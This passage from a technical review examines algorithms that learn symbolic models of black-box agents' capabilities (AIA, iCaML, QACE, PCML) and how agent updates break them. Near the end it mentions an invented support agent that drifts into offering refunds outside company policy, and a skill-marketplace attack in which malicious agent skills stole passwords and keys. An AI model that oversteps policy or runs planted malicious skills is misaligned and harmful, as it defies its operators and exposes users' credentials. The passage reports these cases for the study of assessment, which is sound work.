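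Suppose the truck and the package are in different places in every sampled state, and AIA hasn't yet learned enough about driving to bring them together. Every query about loading then fails. AIA finds no successful state, infers no precondition and settles no pal-tuple, so the proof's central step is false in this case. The third theorem's guarantee also fails, whichever way one reads the pseudocode. If AIA skips a pal-tuple that it couldn't settle, it finishes with a model that omits the effects of loading. If it puts the pal-tuple back in the queue, it repeats the same queries forever.

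AIA can also fail to separate variants that aren't equivalent. In the example, it has no state in which to tell "loading puts the package in the truck" from "loading does nothing". Verma and colleagues keep all the variants that AIA can't separate and call them functionally equivalent, but these two are not. The theorem needs the added condition that the sample contains a suitable successful state for every action. An implementation that can't confirm this should stop after a fixed number of attempts and report the action as undecided.

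Choosing better questions would not remove the requirement altogether, because Angluin's lower bound applies to the search for a first success. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues collected at most 60 start states per domain by letting the agent take random walks. That works well for actions that are often possible. But if an action is possible in only 1 per cent of such states, there is about a 55 per cent chance that none of 60 independent samples will allow it. Users may care a good deal about some of these rare actions, such as one the agent can perform only in an emergency.

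### Experiments

The researchers ran AIA on agents with hidden models from ten domains of the International Planning Competition, using ten problems from each. The table gives the average number of queries. The number of pal-tuples, as Verma and colleagues count them, is twice the product of the two columns before it.

| Domain | Lifted predicates | Actions | Pal-tuples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
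| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |

The number of queries grows far more slowly than the number of candidate models, which is exponential in the number of pal-tuples. Part of the savings in the table comes from its counting method, which pairs every lifted predicate with every action, including pairs that don't fit. Under the stricter count that Nayyar and colleagues use, AIA asked slightly less than one query per pal-tuple in Gripper, Blocksworld and Rovers, if their versions of the domains are comparable. The longest plans had three steps. A query took between 5 and 25 milliseconds in nine of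 the domains and 2.24 seconds in Freecell, so the whole Freecell assessment took about 20 minutes.

In another set of experiments, the simulator reported its states as pictures, and the researchers wrote an image classifier for each predicate. They tested AIA on two small games, Doors and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. AIA recovered the correct model of both. Sokoban, with 35 lifted predicates and three actions, took an average of 201 queries. Doors took 252, though it has only ten lifted predicates and two actions. These make 40 pal-tuples, so AIA needed more than six queries for each. That doesn't fit the paper's remark that the number of queries always stayed below the number of pal-tuples, and it suggests that the size of the vocabulary is a poor predictor of how many queries an assessment needs. Verma and colleagues leave noisy classifiers to future work.

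They also compared AIA with FAMA, the passive learner that treats learning from incomplete logs as a planning problem. AIA took less time per query and converged more steadily. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then went up and down as more traces arrived, so an assessor wouldn't have known when to stop. FAMA also ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, generated an incorrect planning problem for Logistics, and couldn't learn Termes because it doesn't allow negative preconditions.

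The comparison favours AIA, because AIA chose its own questions while the researchers gave FAMA random traces, each three actions long, the same length as AIA's longest plans. The two systems differed both in their evidence and in how they learned from it, and the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Giving FAMA the traces that AIA had chosen would have helped to separate the two effects.

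Lamanna and colleagues made a somewhat fairer comparison between OLAM and FAMA. They let FAMA see all the states and, following its developers' set-up, gave it ten traces of ten states each in 13 domains. OLAM's precision and recall were at least as good as FAMA's in every domain, and it used fewer actions in all but Rover. In Blocksworld, both learned a perfect model, but OLAM needed 80 fewer actions and took 5 seconds, while FAMA took 510.

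Jewett and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of tests itself matters. They trained several learners on the same sets of data. Passive learners solved more problems when trained on transitions OHCAM had chosen than on randomly chosen ones. OHCAM also did far better with its own transitions than with random ones, and within 100 actions it did as well as when it learned from demonstrations by a planner that knew the true model.

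### Asking the agent for its reasons

An assessor could ask far fewer questions if the agent explained its failures. Verma and Srivastava analyse *action precondition queries*, in which the agent names the preconditions of the action that failed. Two queries per action are then enough, one in a state where the action fails and one in a state where it works. Gripper would take six queries instead of 17, and Freecell 20 instead of 535.

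Action precondition queries save the assessor work but can require more of the agent. To answer a plan-outcome query, the agent executes at most as many actions as the plan contains. If it has no explicit model of itself, it can answer an action precondition query only by trying the action in every possible state. The assessor would also have to trust the agent's explanation. Verma and colleagues mention that an assessor could similarly ask an agent that can look ahead internally to predict what would happen, without an external simulator. They note that the resulting model would reflect the agent's self-assessment. It would therefore repeat any mistakes the agent makes about itself.

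### Does questioning yield a causal model?

Verma and Srivastava argue that AIA learns causal models, and that learners that only watch the agent can't be relied on to do so. They use Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause. A fact is a cause of an outcome if both occurred, if changing the fact while holding suitable other facts at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and if the cause includes nothing unnecessary.

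AIA intervenes on the start state to learn which facts make an action possible, and on the choice of action to learn what the action changes. The theorem in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* states that the learned model contains all the causal relations in the agent's true model and no others.

Some passive learners avoid spurious preconditions, such as the requirement that a crate be blue, by deleting all conditions that no action can change. This fails if the robot can also paint crates. A passive learner can also miss a real precondition. If all of a delivery robot's recorded trips stayed within one city, the learner can't tell from the log whether the robot can drive to another, and dropping the same-city condition may remove a real restriction.

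The argument is convincing for preconditions. Intervention adds less for effects in the classical setting, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. If a package is in the truck after loading and wasn't there before, a recording is enough to show that loading put it there. Intervention helps with effects that aren't visible in a recording, such as when the agent paints a block red that was already red.

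The theorem is stronger than its proof supports. The proof assumes that, by the earlier result about AIA, the learned model has exactly the same pal-tuples as the true one. But AIA guarantees only that the two are functionally equivalent, and equivalent models can contain different causes. For example, a Blocksworld model with the superfluous condition that the hand is not empty answers every legal query correctly, but it includes the non-empty hand in what makes stacking possible, while the true model does not. Verma and Srivastava recognise that such linked variables allow only soft interventions, but the theorem makes no exception for them.

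Facts that no action can change cause a similar problem. OLAM couldn't remove its superfluous preconditions because it can only reach states that its own actions produce. An assessor can test such facts if the simulator accepts a state in which, say, a location has a different colour. If the simulator accepts only states that the agent could reach by acting, questioning can't test these facts any more than exploration can.

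The user's vocabulary may also lack a predicate for the cause of an outcome. If a simulator's designer made all the red blocks of foam, an assessor who swaps a red block for a blue one may unknowingly swap a light block for a heavy one. The arm fails to lift the blue block, and because the vocabulary has no predicate for weight, colour appears as the reason in the learned model.

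## Learning what an agent can achieve, and dropping the assumption of certain outcomes

AIA learns what an agent's commands do, so its results are of little use when the commands are keystrokes or motor commands. In the Zelda-like game, pressing W moves Link up one cell if he already faces up and nothing is in the way. If he faces another direction, he only turns. AIA would return the same description for a program that always wins and for one that walks Link into Ganon, which loses the game. Similarly, a cafe robot's planner turns "pick up the can" into different joint movements depending on what else is on the table, so the owner couldn't learn from a correct model of the joints whether the robot can clear a table.

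### Finding capabilities in changes the user can see

Verma and colleagues designed iCaML (interactive capability model learning), an algorithm that starts without any list of capabilities. Its inputs are the agent, a simulator and the user's predicates. The seven predicates for the Zelda-like game cover where things are, which cells are walls or empty, whether Link has the key or has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and what Link is standing next to.

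The assessor first gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records every state it passes through. iCaML translates these states into the user's predicates. Many successive states are then identical (Link turning on the spot changes none of the seven predicates), so iCaML keeps only the points where something changes. Each change becomes a candidate capability, whose effects are the differences between the states before and after it. For example, Ganon might be alive in cell 5 with Link beside him, and in the next distinct state Ganon is dead and cell 5 is empty. iCaML then replaces Link, Ganon and the cells with variables and merges candidates that now have the same form.

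These descriptions are incomplete for the same reasons as any description learned from successful runs, so iCaML completes them by querying the agent. It uses AIA's method to find a start state and a plan that distinguish two variants of a description. But the plan's steps are capabilities such as "defeat Ganon", which the agent has no command for, and the keystrokes that defeat Ganon depend on where Link is standing. iCaML therefore computes the states the plan should pass through, converts them into concrete game states, and asks whether the agent can get from each state to the next. The agent answers by trying, using whatever planner or policy it has.

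For instance, iCaML may need to determine whether Ganon must be alive or dead before Link can defeat him. In the start state, Link is next to a living Ganon, and the target is the same state without Ganon. The agent reaches the target, so iCaML discards the variant in which Ganon must already be dead. The finished description has four preconditions: the player is in one cell, the monster is in another, the monster is alive, and the player is next to it. Afterwards, the monster is dead and no longer in its cell, the cell is empty, and the player is no longer next to the monster.

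In AIA, a failed test means that the environment doesn't allow the action, as when a truck can't load a package. Here, when a game agent fails to reach the target state, there may be no route, or there may be one that its policy never takes. The experiments used two kinds of agent in four small games. Some agents searched for a route with the standard A* algorithm, and others followed policies that the researchers wrote by hand. The policy agents needed more queries in almost every case, because many of the proposed routes didn't match their policies. But they answered each query faster, since the search agents went through the whole state space every time. For both, the number of queries grew with the size of the grid.

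### What the theorems about discovery guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results for agents in a deterministic, fully observable and stationary environment. The learned model accounts for every change in the recorded traces. It is "maximally consistent", meaning that adding any precondition or effect would contradict something an agent with those traces could do. Everything the model allows is "realizable" by the agent. If random traces keep arriving and each capability has some chance of appearing in them, iCaML will eventually discover every capability the vocabulary can express.

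All four results require local connectivity, which means that whenever two game states look the same to the user, the agent must be able to get from one to the other. States that differ only in the direction Link faces meet this condition, because he can always turn round. Suppose instead that Link needed arrows to defeat Ganon, that he couldn't get new ones, and that the user had no predicate for them. Link would look the same to the user with an empty quiver as with a full one, but the description "can defeat Ganon" would be true only with the full one.

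Realizability is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that *some* sequence of primitive actions leads from the precondition to the effect, not that the agent can find it. This makes no difference for an agent that searches exhaustively. For a policy agent, the theorem guarantees only an upper limit on what the agent could do, which a model of the keystrokes would also provide. iCaML's questions test the policy itself, which is more informative, but only in the states they cover. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will behave the same way in other states.

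### Do the descriptions help people?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the five keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities that iCaML had learned: going next to Ganon, the key or the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door. Participants picked a short summary for each description and then answered five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which of several sequences of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from the first to the second.

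A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. That left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper reports 23 discarded responses, but these group sizes imply 24.) The capability group answered faster on all five questions, with p-values below 0.05, and got more answers right, though the researchers tested only the times for significance.

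The capability group also understood what it had read. All 43 members chose the intended summary for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91 per cent chose the intended summary and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84 per cent chose it and the rest thought the capability was breaking the key.

The speed advantage is less impressive than it looks. In the paper's sample question, the keystroke group had to trace sequences of ten or more key presses across the grid, which takes longer than reading a few capability names, however well someone understands the keys. The questions also left out the judgements that matter most for safety, which are deciding whether to give the agent a job and spotting a side effect in advance. The study is decent evidence that untrained people can read these descriptions and plan with them, but it would still be worth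 studying whether they trust the agent in the right cases.

### One action with several outcomes

Someone who knows only the seven predicates can't tell which way Link is facing, so to them, pressing W in the same state sometimes moves him and sometimes doesn't, even though the game involves no chance. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) gives the example of turning off a computer. To most people the result is uncertain, because the computer occasionally stays on. A computer scientist who knows when that happens can treat the action as deterministic, with an effect that depends on the state. A better vocabulary can remove this kind of uncertainty, but it is unlikely to help with a gripper that sometimes slips.

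Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) describe a cafe robot with a command called pick-item in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*. The robot needs an empty arm and a charged battery, and must be at the same place as the item. When these conditions are met and it tries to pick up a can, it ends up holding the can in 70 per cent of attempts. Its battery runs out in 20 per cent, and nothing happens in the other 10 per cent.

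Suppose a learner that assumes outcomes are certain runs one test for each of four predicates: whether the robot is holding the can, whether the can is still on the table, whether the arm is empty, and whether the battery has charge. Each of the first three tests has a 70 per cent chance of showing the result of a successful pick-up, and the fourth has an 80 per cent chance of showing a charged battery. All four match a successful pick-up in 0.7³ × 0.8, or about 27 per cent, of assessments. The user then reads that picking up always works, and learns nothing about the flat battery. In another 3 per cent, the results match one of the two failures, so the user reads that the command never picks anything up. In the remaining 70 per cent, the learner has combined different runs into an outcome that never occurs, such as a can that is both in the robot's hand and on the table.

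Using a single run for all four predicates would prevent these mixtures, but the learner would still report one outcome as the only one, because it assumes that outcomes are certain. *Learning Action Models* (2015) describes a learner who knows that a coin is fake and always lands the same way up, so she learns which way from one toss. If she were wrong about the coin, she would be just as certain after one toss.

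A learner that works from a log has the opposite problem, because it receives too many outcomes. If the log contains both a successful and a failed pick-up, elimination leaves no candidate models, so the assessor at least knows that something is wrong.

### QACE: asking the same question several times

The 2023 paper extends AIA to uncertain outcomes with QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation). Like AIA, QACE is given the names of the agent's commands and settles one pal-tuple at a time. Because there are infinitely many candidate models with probabilities, QACE first learns which outcomes each command can have, leaving out the probabilities, and then counts how often each outcome occurred to estimate them.

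QACE's queries contain a policy instead of a fixed plan. A plan such as "pick up the can, drive to the dishwasher, put it in" no longer works if the robot fails to pick up the can. A policy specifies what to do in each situation. For example, the robot picks up an item from the table if its arm is empty, and goes to the dishwasher if it is holding an item elsewhere. The agent runs the policy η times, and each run ends when the robot reaches a specified condition or has taken a maximum number of steps. To find the policy, QACE compares two variants as AIA does, but with a planner for uncertain outcomes. The policy must end in a disagreement between the variants, whichever outcomes occur.

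Verma and colleagues prove that before QACE adds probabilities, its model is sound, meaning that it contains no transition the agent can't make. The model is also complete, meaning that it contains every transition the agent can make, if the learner's predicates are the same as the true model's. In a second theorem, they show that the probabilities converge to the true ones as η goes to infinity.

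The convergence theorem also requires the effects to be *identifiable*, meaning that there is a state from which every outcome looks different. Suppose a robot's attempt to close a door sometimes closes it and sometimes does nothing. The assessor can tell these outcomes apart if the door starts open, but not if it starts closed, so a run that starts with the door closed shouldn't count towards either outcome. The proof leaves such runs out, but the algorithm as described divides by the total number of runs.

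η doesn't appear in the completeness theorem, but the theorem can't hold for every η. The experiments used η = 5, and five attempts at pick-item have a 59 per cent chance of never producing the outcome in which nothing happens. The full algorithm does better, because each command comes up in many queries. According to the paper, it runs each command at least 2 × |P| × η times, where |P| is the number of predicates. With five predicates that makes 50 runs, which would almost certainly reveal an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent. But there is about a 60 per cent chance that 50 runs would miss an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent, and the user would then get a model in which that outcome can't happen.

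### Measuring the error of a model with probabilities

Counting wrong pal-tuples no longer works once a model can be right about the outcomes and wrong about their frequency. Verma and colleagues use the variational distance, which averages the error in the predicted probabilities:

δ(T′, M) = (1 / |D|) · Σ |P_T′(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|

Here T′ is the agent's true model, M is the learned one, and D is a set of test transitions, each made up of a state s, a capability c and a resulting state s′. A distance of zero is a perfect score. Suppose M gives pick-item a 100 per cent chance of success. If M's errors on the three possible transitions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

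Because the measure is an average, it gives no extra weight to harmful outcomes. If an agent loses the key 5 per cent of the time when it opens a door, a model that omits this has a distance of 0.05 on that action. A model that gets the frequency of two harmless outcomes wrong by five percentage points has the same distance.

The distance between QACE's learned models and the true models was about zero for all five agents tested. The cafe robot ran in a realistic simulator with its own motion planner. The other four (a warehouse robot, a driver, a first responder and a lift controller) came from planning benchmarks, so their true models were already in a form that QACE can express. For each agent, the researchers trained on one small problem with at most seven objects and tested on problems with twice as many.

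The researchers compared QACE with two versions of GLIB, the system that sets itself unfamiliar goals, on the four benchmark agents. QACE needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that the better-performing version of GLIB took to reach its own best score. It also finished sooner for every agent except the warehouse robot, where GLIB was slightly faster. For this comparison the researchers used a cruder measure, the share of 3,500 real transitions for which an outcome sampled from the model differed from the real one. On this measure, even a perfect model would mispredict pick-item 46 per cent of the time, because two independent attempts often end differently. The scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with the true model's score.

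### PCML: discovering capabilities that don't always work

iCaML discovers capabilities but assumes certain outcomes, and QACE handles uncertain outcomes but needs a list of capabilities. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, combine the two in a method called PCML. It is meant for agents such as robots controlled by language models, which plan in ways that nobody can easily inspect and often fail.

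In PCML, a capability starts from an *intent*, a change that the assessor asks the agent to bring about. Intents come from changes already observed. If the agent has at some point put the red block on the blue one, "red on blue" becomes an intent, and so does every similar combination of blocks. This avoids a long list of grammatical requests that no agent could carry out. The assessor gives the agent an intent and records the states before and after the attempt, whether or not the agent succeeded. The learned description lists conditions and, for each one, the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Unlike a STRIPS precondition, a condition may contain "or".

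PCML builds two models from the same evidence. The pessimistic model predicts an outcome only where the agent has actually produced it. The optimistic model also predicts it everywhere that the evidence hasn't ruled it out. Suppose an agent in a grid world has fetched the blue key when starting from the north-west, has failed from the south-west, and has never tried from the north-east. The pessimistic model predicts success only from the north-west, while the optimistic model also predicts it from the north-east. Where the two disagree, the assessor lacks evidence, so PCML sends the agent there. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* constructs something like the optimistic model for deterministic agents. It lists several possible outcomes per action, covering everything predicted by any candidate model that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It lists several because the assessor doesn't know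 which is correct, not necessarily because the outcome is random.

Finding a good test is a planning problem in its own right. PCML looks for a policy after which the two models predict very different states. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, which explores a tree of possible moves by simulating many sequences and spending more time on the promising ones. At each state s it picks the capability c with the highest value of

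Q(s, c) + κ · √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q(s, c) is PCML's estimate of the disagreement it will find after using c, N(s) is how many times the search has visited s, and N(s, c) is how many times it has tried c there. The second term is large for capabilities that the search has rarely tried, and κ sets the weight of this term.

Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of PCML. PCML-E tracks the exact probability of every state under both models. PCML-S follows sampled states and scores a point whenever it reaches a state that is possible under only one of the models. If the agent ends up in such a state, that single observation refutes the other model. In the experiments, the agent ran each policy 25 times, and PCML usually began the next test from one of the end states, favouring those it had seldom tried.

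### When the two models agree

The pessimistic and optimistic models are both complete, meaning that they cover every transition in the evidence. The pessimistic model is also sound, meaning that it predicts nothing beyond the evidence. The paper's first theorem calls the optimistic model sound too, but the proof shows only that it is complete. It could hardly be sound, since it is meant to predict transitions that nobody has seen. Some finite set of transitions is always enough to make the two models agree. Once they agree, and the agent has shown every possible effect of every capability in every state, both are equivalent to the true model. With unlimited samples, the variational distance from the true model goes to zero. All these results assume that the vocabulary can express the true model.

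The result depends mostly on the condition that every effect has been seen, but the paper's last theorem, that agreement makes every complete model correct, omits this condition from its statement. Agreement alone doesn't show that the models are right. If a capability has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong in some state, there is a 78 per cent chance that 25 runs from that state will all go well. Both models then predict that it can't go wrong there, and because they agree, nothing prompts PCML to test it there again. In the experiments, PCML could stop after 20 queries in a row had added nothing new.

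More theory wouldn't remove this difficulty entirely. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves that when a capability works like a rule and has to hold in the worst case, black-box testing on a sample of cases can't in general certify a property of all cases. This is true even if the system is only a logic circuit of limited size. PCML's theorems are compatible with that result because they require evidence from all the cases.

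### What PCML found

The agents included a grid-world player in the MiniGrid environment, the conventional planner LAO*, and a simulated robot arm based on the SayCan design, which uses a language model to choose among a robot's skills. The table shows some of the behaviour in the learned models.

| Agent | Request | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Go to the north-west | Gets there 10% of the time, and picks up a key and opens a door it doesn't need |
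| MiniGrid | Get the blue key in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west, but fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; 40% of the time it picks up the whole tower |
| LAO* | Place block A | Always puts it on C if C is clear, and otherwise on B |

A user would want to know all of these, and would be unlikely to guess that the MiniGrid agent has more trouble with a key when it is nearby. Some of the SayCan arm's failures come from its object detector, which often takes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. The LAO* planner can put A on B, but chooses C because of how it breaks ties. PCML can't yet tell such a preference from an inability, as Bramblett and colleagues acknowledge. Someone reading the model could conclude that A will never end up on B while C is clear,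 but that would stop being true as soon as a new goal required A to be on B.

The MiniGrid agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the SayCan arm on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A third agent, which moved blocks in a rendered scene, used Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. These were small models even in 2025, and much stronger ones exist now. The percentages in the table describe these particular agents, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would succeed in stacking two blocks. The method doesn't depend on the language model, but a better agent will fail less often, and rarer failures take more runs to find.

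To judge how PCML chooses tests, the researchers compared it with a version that sent the agent through random sequences of 30 capabilities. Nobody has the true model of a language-model agent, so they estimated the variational distance from a separate sample of a thousand episodes. PCML-S ended with a distance about 60 per cent lower than random testing in MiniGrid and about 20 per cent lower with the SayCan arm. In the cooking game Overcooked, where the agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, PCML-E did better than PCML-S and ended with a distance 60 per cent lower than random testing. In Blocksworld, random testing needed 19 times as many executions to match PCML. The gain was small for SayCan because the arm behaved so erratically that even random tests kept producing something new.

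These scores don't measure how well PCML predicts outright failure, though users need those predictions too. Before computing the scores, the researchers removed all rules under which the agent never achieves its intent, and all capabilities that it never achieved during learning. This would remove the rule that the MiniGrid agent fails when it starts near the key. The comparison therefore shows only that PCML predicts better where the agent sometimes succeeds.

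PCML's models also don't generalise to other objects. Bramblett and colleagues tried replacing particular objects and places with variables, as iCaML and QACE do, but got poor scores. The MiniGrid agent could fetch the key from some quadrants and not others, even though the quadrants were connected in the same way. So a PCML model describes what one agent does with a particular set of blocks on a particular table, and a user who adds a fifth block needs to run new tests.

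### One state in full view, one true model

PCML doesn't assume certain outcomes or need a ready-made list of capabilities, but it still assumes that the assessor sees the truth value of every predicate at every step. The learned probabilities include the effects of anything the predicates don't cover. If the vocabulary has no predicate for two blocks being close together, the detector's mistakes look random in the learned model, and the figure of 6 per cent depends on how often the blocks were close during the tests. A user who keeps the blocks further apart may get a different success rate from the same robot.

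The theorems also still assume a single true model, which Bramblett and colleagues write as M*. The convergence proof relies on the law of large numbers, so all runs of a capability from a given state must be samples from the same distribution for the observed frequencies to converge to the true ones. If the agent learns between runs, or its maker replaces the language model halfway through the tests, the observed frequencies average over two different agents, and more runs won't bring them closer to the current agent's true frequencies.

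## What goes wrong when the agent changes

The methods described so far all assume that the evidence reflects one true model of the agent. Let Mₜ be the agent's true model at time t, expressed in the user's vocabulary. The agent is stationary if Mₜ stays the same from the first recorded transition to the last time the user relies on the learned model. The definition includes the period of use because a model that was correct in March may be wrong after the agent changes in April.

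Learning by elimination depends on stationarity before anyone uses the result. For a transition τ, let C(τ) be the set of models that could have produced it, which the elimination table gives for each predicate. After n transitions, the learner keeps only the models in

C(τ₁) ∩ C(τ₂) ∩ … ∩ C(τₙ)

Each transition's set of models contains the one that was true when the transition took place. If the same model was true throughout, it is in every set and the learner keeps it. But if the agent changed after the fifth transition, the first five sets may not contain its current model, so the learner may discard it. Any model the learner keeps may never have been true of the agent. Nayyar and colleagues designed a method for agents that have changed, but their proof that the learned model fits the new observations still requires all of those observations to come from the same changed model.

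### Changed agents and missing predicates

Suppose sampling at half charge worked in March and fails in June. If the maker updated the rover between two assessments, each set of evidence is sound by itself, and the user only has to stop using the old model. If the update arrived during an assessment, the evidence mixes behaviour from before and after the change. Or the rover may be unchanged, and sampling may depend on something the vocabulary leaves out, such as the temperature of the drill.

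*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical case of this last kind. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they get worse afterwards. The alarm system reacts sooner for patients with a high risk score. When the first system's maker recalibrates it, the alarms change too, although nobody has modified the alarm system. A symbolic model of the alarm system could still be correct as written, but its predicate "high risk" would now apply to different patients.

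Whether an agent is stationary depends on what the vocabulary covers. An agent with a fixed program and a growing memory has one fixed model if the vocabulary has predicates for the contents of its memory. Without them, its model changes as its memory grows.

A simulator can help tell these cases apart. The assessor reloads the complete simulator state from an old test, not just a state in which the same predicates are true, and repeats the test. If a deterministic agent now answers differently, the agent itself has changed, because everything around it is the same. If it answers as before, but its answer varies with details that the predicates don't describe, the vocabulary is missing a predicate.

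### Two changes to the rover

Nayyar and colleagues give the example of an update after which the rover needs a full battery to collect a rock sample. The table compares this with a smaller change, after which the rover no longer puts a sample into a full store.

| Version of sample_rock | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Equipped, at the waypoint, battery_half | Sample taken, store_full, battery_reserve, not battery_half |
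| Battery change | Equipped, at the waypoint, battery_full | Sample taken, store_full, battery_half, not battery_full |
| Store change | Equipped, at the waypoint, battery_half, not store_full | Same as the original |

After the battery change, every successful run starts with a full battery and ends with a half-charged one. Suppose a full battery doesn't also count as half charged. Then battery_half is false at the start, and according to the old model the rover couldn't have taken the sample, so one successful run is enough to show that the model is wrong. Nayyar and colleagues define battery_half so that a full battery does count as half charged. Under their definition, the run satisfies the old precondition but still contradicts the old model's predicted effects, because the model predicts that battery_half will become false and it stays true.

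Nayyar and colleagues use this update as an example of lost abilities, which are hard to detect by watching an agent. Any successful run shows that the action has changed, even if it doesn't show that half a charge is no longer enough, so the update isn't the clearest example.

The store change is much harder to notice. Every successful run now starts with room in the store and ends with the store full, as the old model predicts, so successful runs never contradict that model. A mission planner who schedules two samples for the same store will discover the change when the second attempt fails. Yet the store change alters only one pal-tuple, compared with five for the battery change.

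Srivastava and Verma give a simpler case. A robot that could drive straight from the lab to the warehouse now goes by way of the factory. Both legs of the trip succeed, and neither shows that the direct route has become impossible. The detour suggests that it has, but the robot might have had some other reason to visit the factory.

### What each learner returns

Suppose an assessor combines successful runs from before and after an update, and in one of the older runs, a sample went into a full store. As before, the battery can be at only one level at a time.

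For the battery change, elimination finds no model, because battery_half goes from true to false in the old runs and from false to true in the new ones, and no combination of modes allows both. For the store change, elimination returns the old model. "Not store_full" is now a precondition, but the old run with a full store rules it out. With only the new runs, the assessor would have left the question open instead of getting it wrong.

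SAM makes the same mistake about the store, and its safety guarantee no longer holds. After the battery change, it drops both charge levels from the preconditions and puts battery_half in both the add list and the delete list. STRIPS normally applies deletes before adds, so the model predicts that the rover will be both half charged and on reserve. An implementation that also checked SAM's upper limit on effects would detect that no set of effects satisfies both limits.

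Even without old logs, AIA can go wrong if the agent is updated while AIA is querying it. Suppose AIA has learned the preconditions of sample_rock and is about to test the effects when the battery change takes place. It tests the action from a half-charged state, and the action fails because sampling now needs a full battery. AIA then needs a state that contains everything in the failed one and in which sampling works. No such state exists, because the battery can't be both half-charged and full, so AIA either never finishes or leaves out the effects. If the store change happens at the same point, AIA may not detect it. AIA has already concluded that the store doesn't matter, it never returns to a settled pal-tuple, and its remaining queries may all start with room in the store.

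Learners that allow for chance are less likely to show that the agent has changed. Suppose 40 attempts at sampling on half charge succeeded before the battery change and ten failed after it. QACE or PCML would estimate that sampling works 80 per cent of the time, although the true rate was 100 per cent before the change and zero after it.

| Learner and evidence | Battery change | Store change |
|---|---|---|
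| Elimination, successes only | No model | Stale |
| FAMA, with all states recorded | No model | Stale |
| SAM, successes only | Mixed | Stale |
| VSLAM, successes and failures | No model | No model, if the rover fails in a state where it once succeeded |
| AIA, interrupted by the update | Unfinished, or without the effects | Stale, if it had already tested the store |
| QACE and PCML, runs from both periods | Mixed | Mixed, or stale if no later run starts with a full store |

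OLAM also can't recover when the agent changes. Nayyar and colleagues point out that it and similar systems keep adding observations to a model but don't handle new ones that conflict with the old. OHCAM would probably do better because it doesn't eliminate candidates, so the model that fits the changed agent could still be chosen once enough new evidence outweighed the old.

Getting no model is the most useful of these failures, since the user at least knows that something is wrong. If the records have dates, the assessor can also try the early and late records separately. If each set yields a model but the combined records don't, a change in the agent is a more likely explanation than random sensor errors, which would turn up in both sets.

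### Evidence that deployed agents change

Srivastava and Verma's 2025 tutorial lists software updates, new deployments and adaptation to a user's needs as causes of change. For agents built on language models, CERRE also lists fine-tuning on other data, further training on human feedback, extra tools, rewritten system prompts and altered safety filters. In one of its hypothetical cases, the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

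Somebody decides to make those changes, but an agent can also change through its own work. In *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026) argue that a record of an agent's initial prompt or configuration describes only its starting point. They give the invented example of a customer-support agent that, over thousands of complaints, gradually begins to offer partial refunds that company policy doesn't cover. In a symbolic model of this agent, the refund action would have lost the precondition that policy covers the refund.

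Some agents also keep a library of "skills", which are stored procedures with conditions for when to use them. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and describes how skills are added, revised and retired after deployment. In one benchmark it cites, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. So an agent that extends its own library may get slightly worse. The survey also describes an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a marketplace and stole passwords and access keys. An assessment made before an agent installed one of these skills could not have listed the theft as a side effect.

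These sources show how agents can change but not how often they do. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) measured this for Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 for things like latency, freezes and conversation structure. The researchers compared the scores with the dates of three logged releases that changed Zara's behaviour.

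Zara's reliability score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, and most of the change happened between releases. The largest jump, of 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, about seven weeks after the latest release. Zhang and Esposito can't tell what caused it. The firm may have changed a setting outside its code repository, or the vendor may have updated the language model without changing its name. The mix of people interviewed may also have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs had risen from 17 to 27 per cent during the spring. Only the first two explanations involve a change in the agent, while under the third its behaviour would depend on something the scores don't record.

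The measurement also changed when a second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. This hid almost all of the improvement in the raw averages. An assessor who retrains the image classifier behind a predicate could similarly find differences between two models of an agent even though the agent had not changed.

This study covers one agent, and little can be learned about preconditions and effects from a reliability score. The study is still good evidence that a list of releases can omit much of what happens to a deployed system.

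### Can the assessor simply start again?

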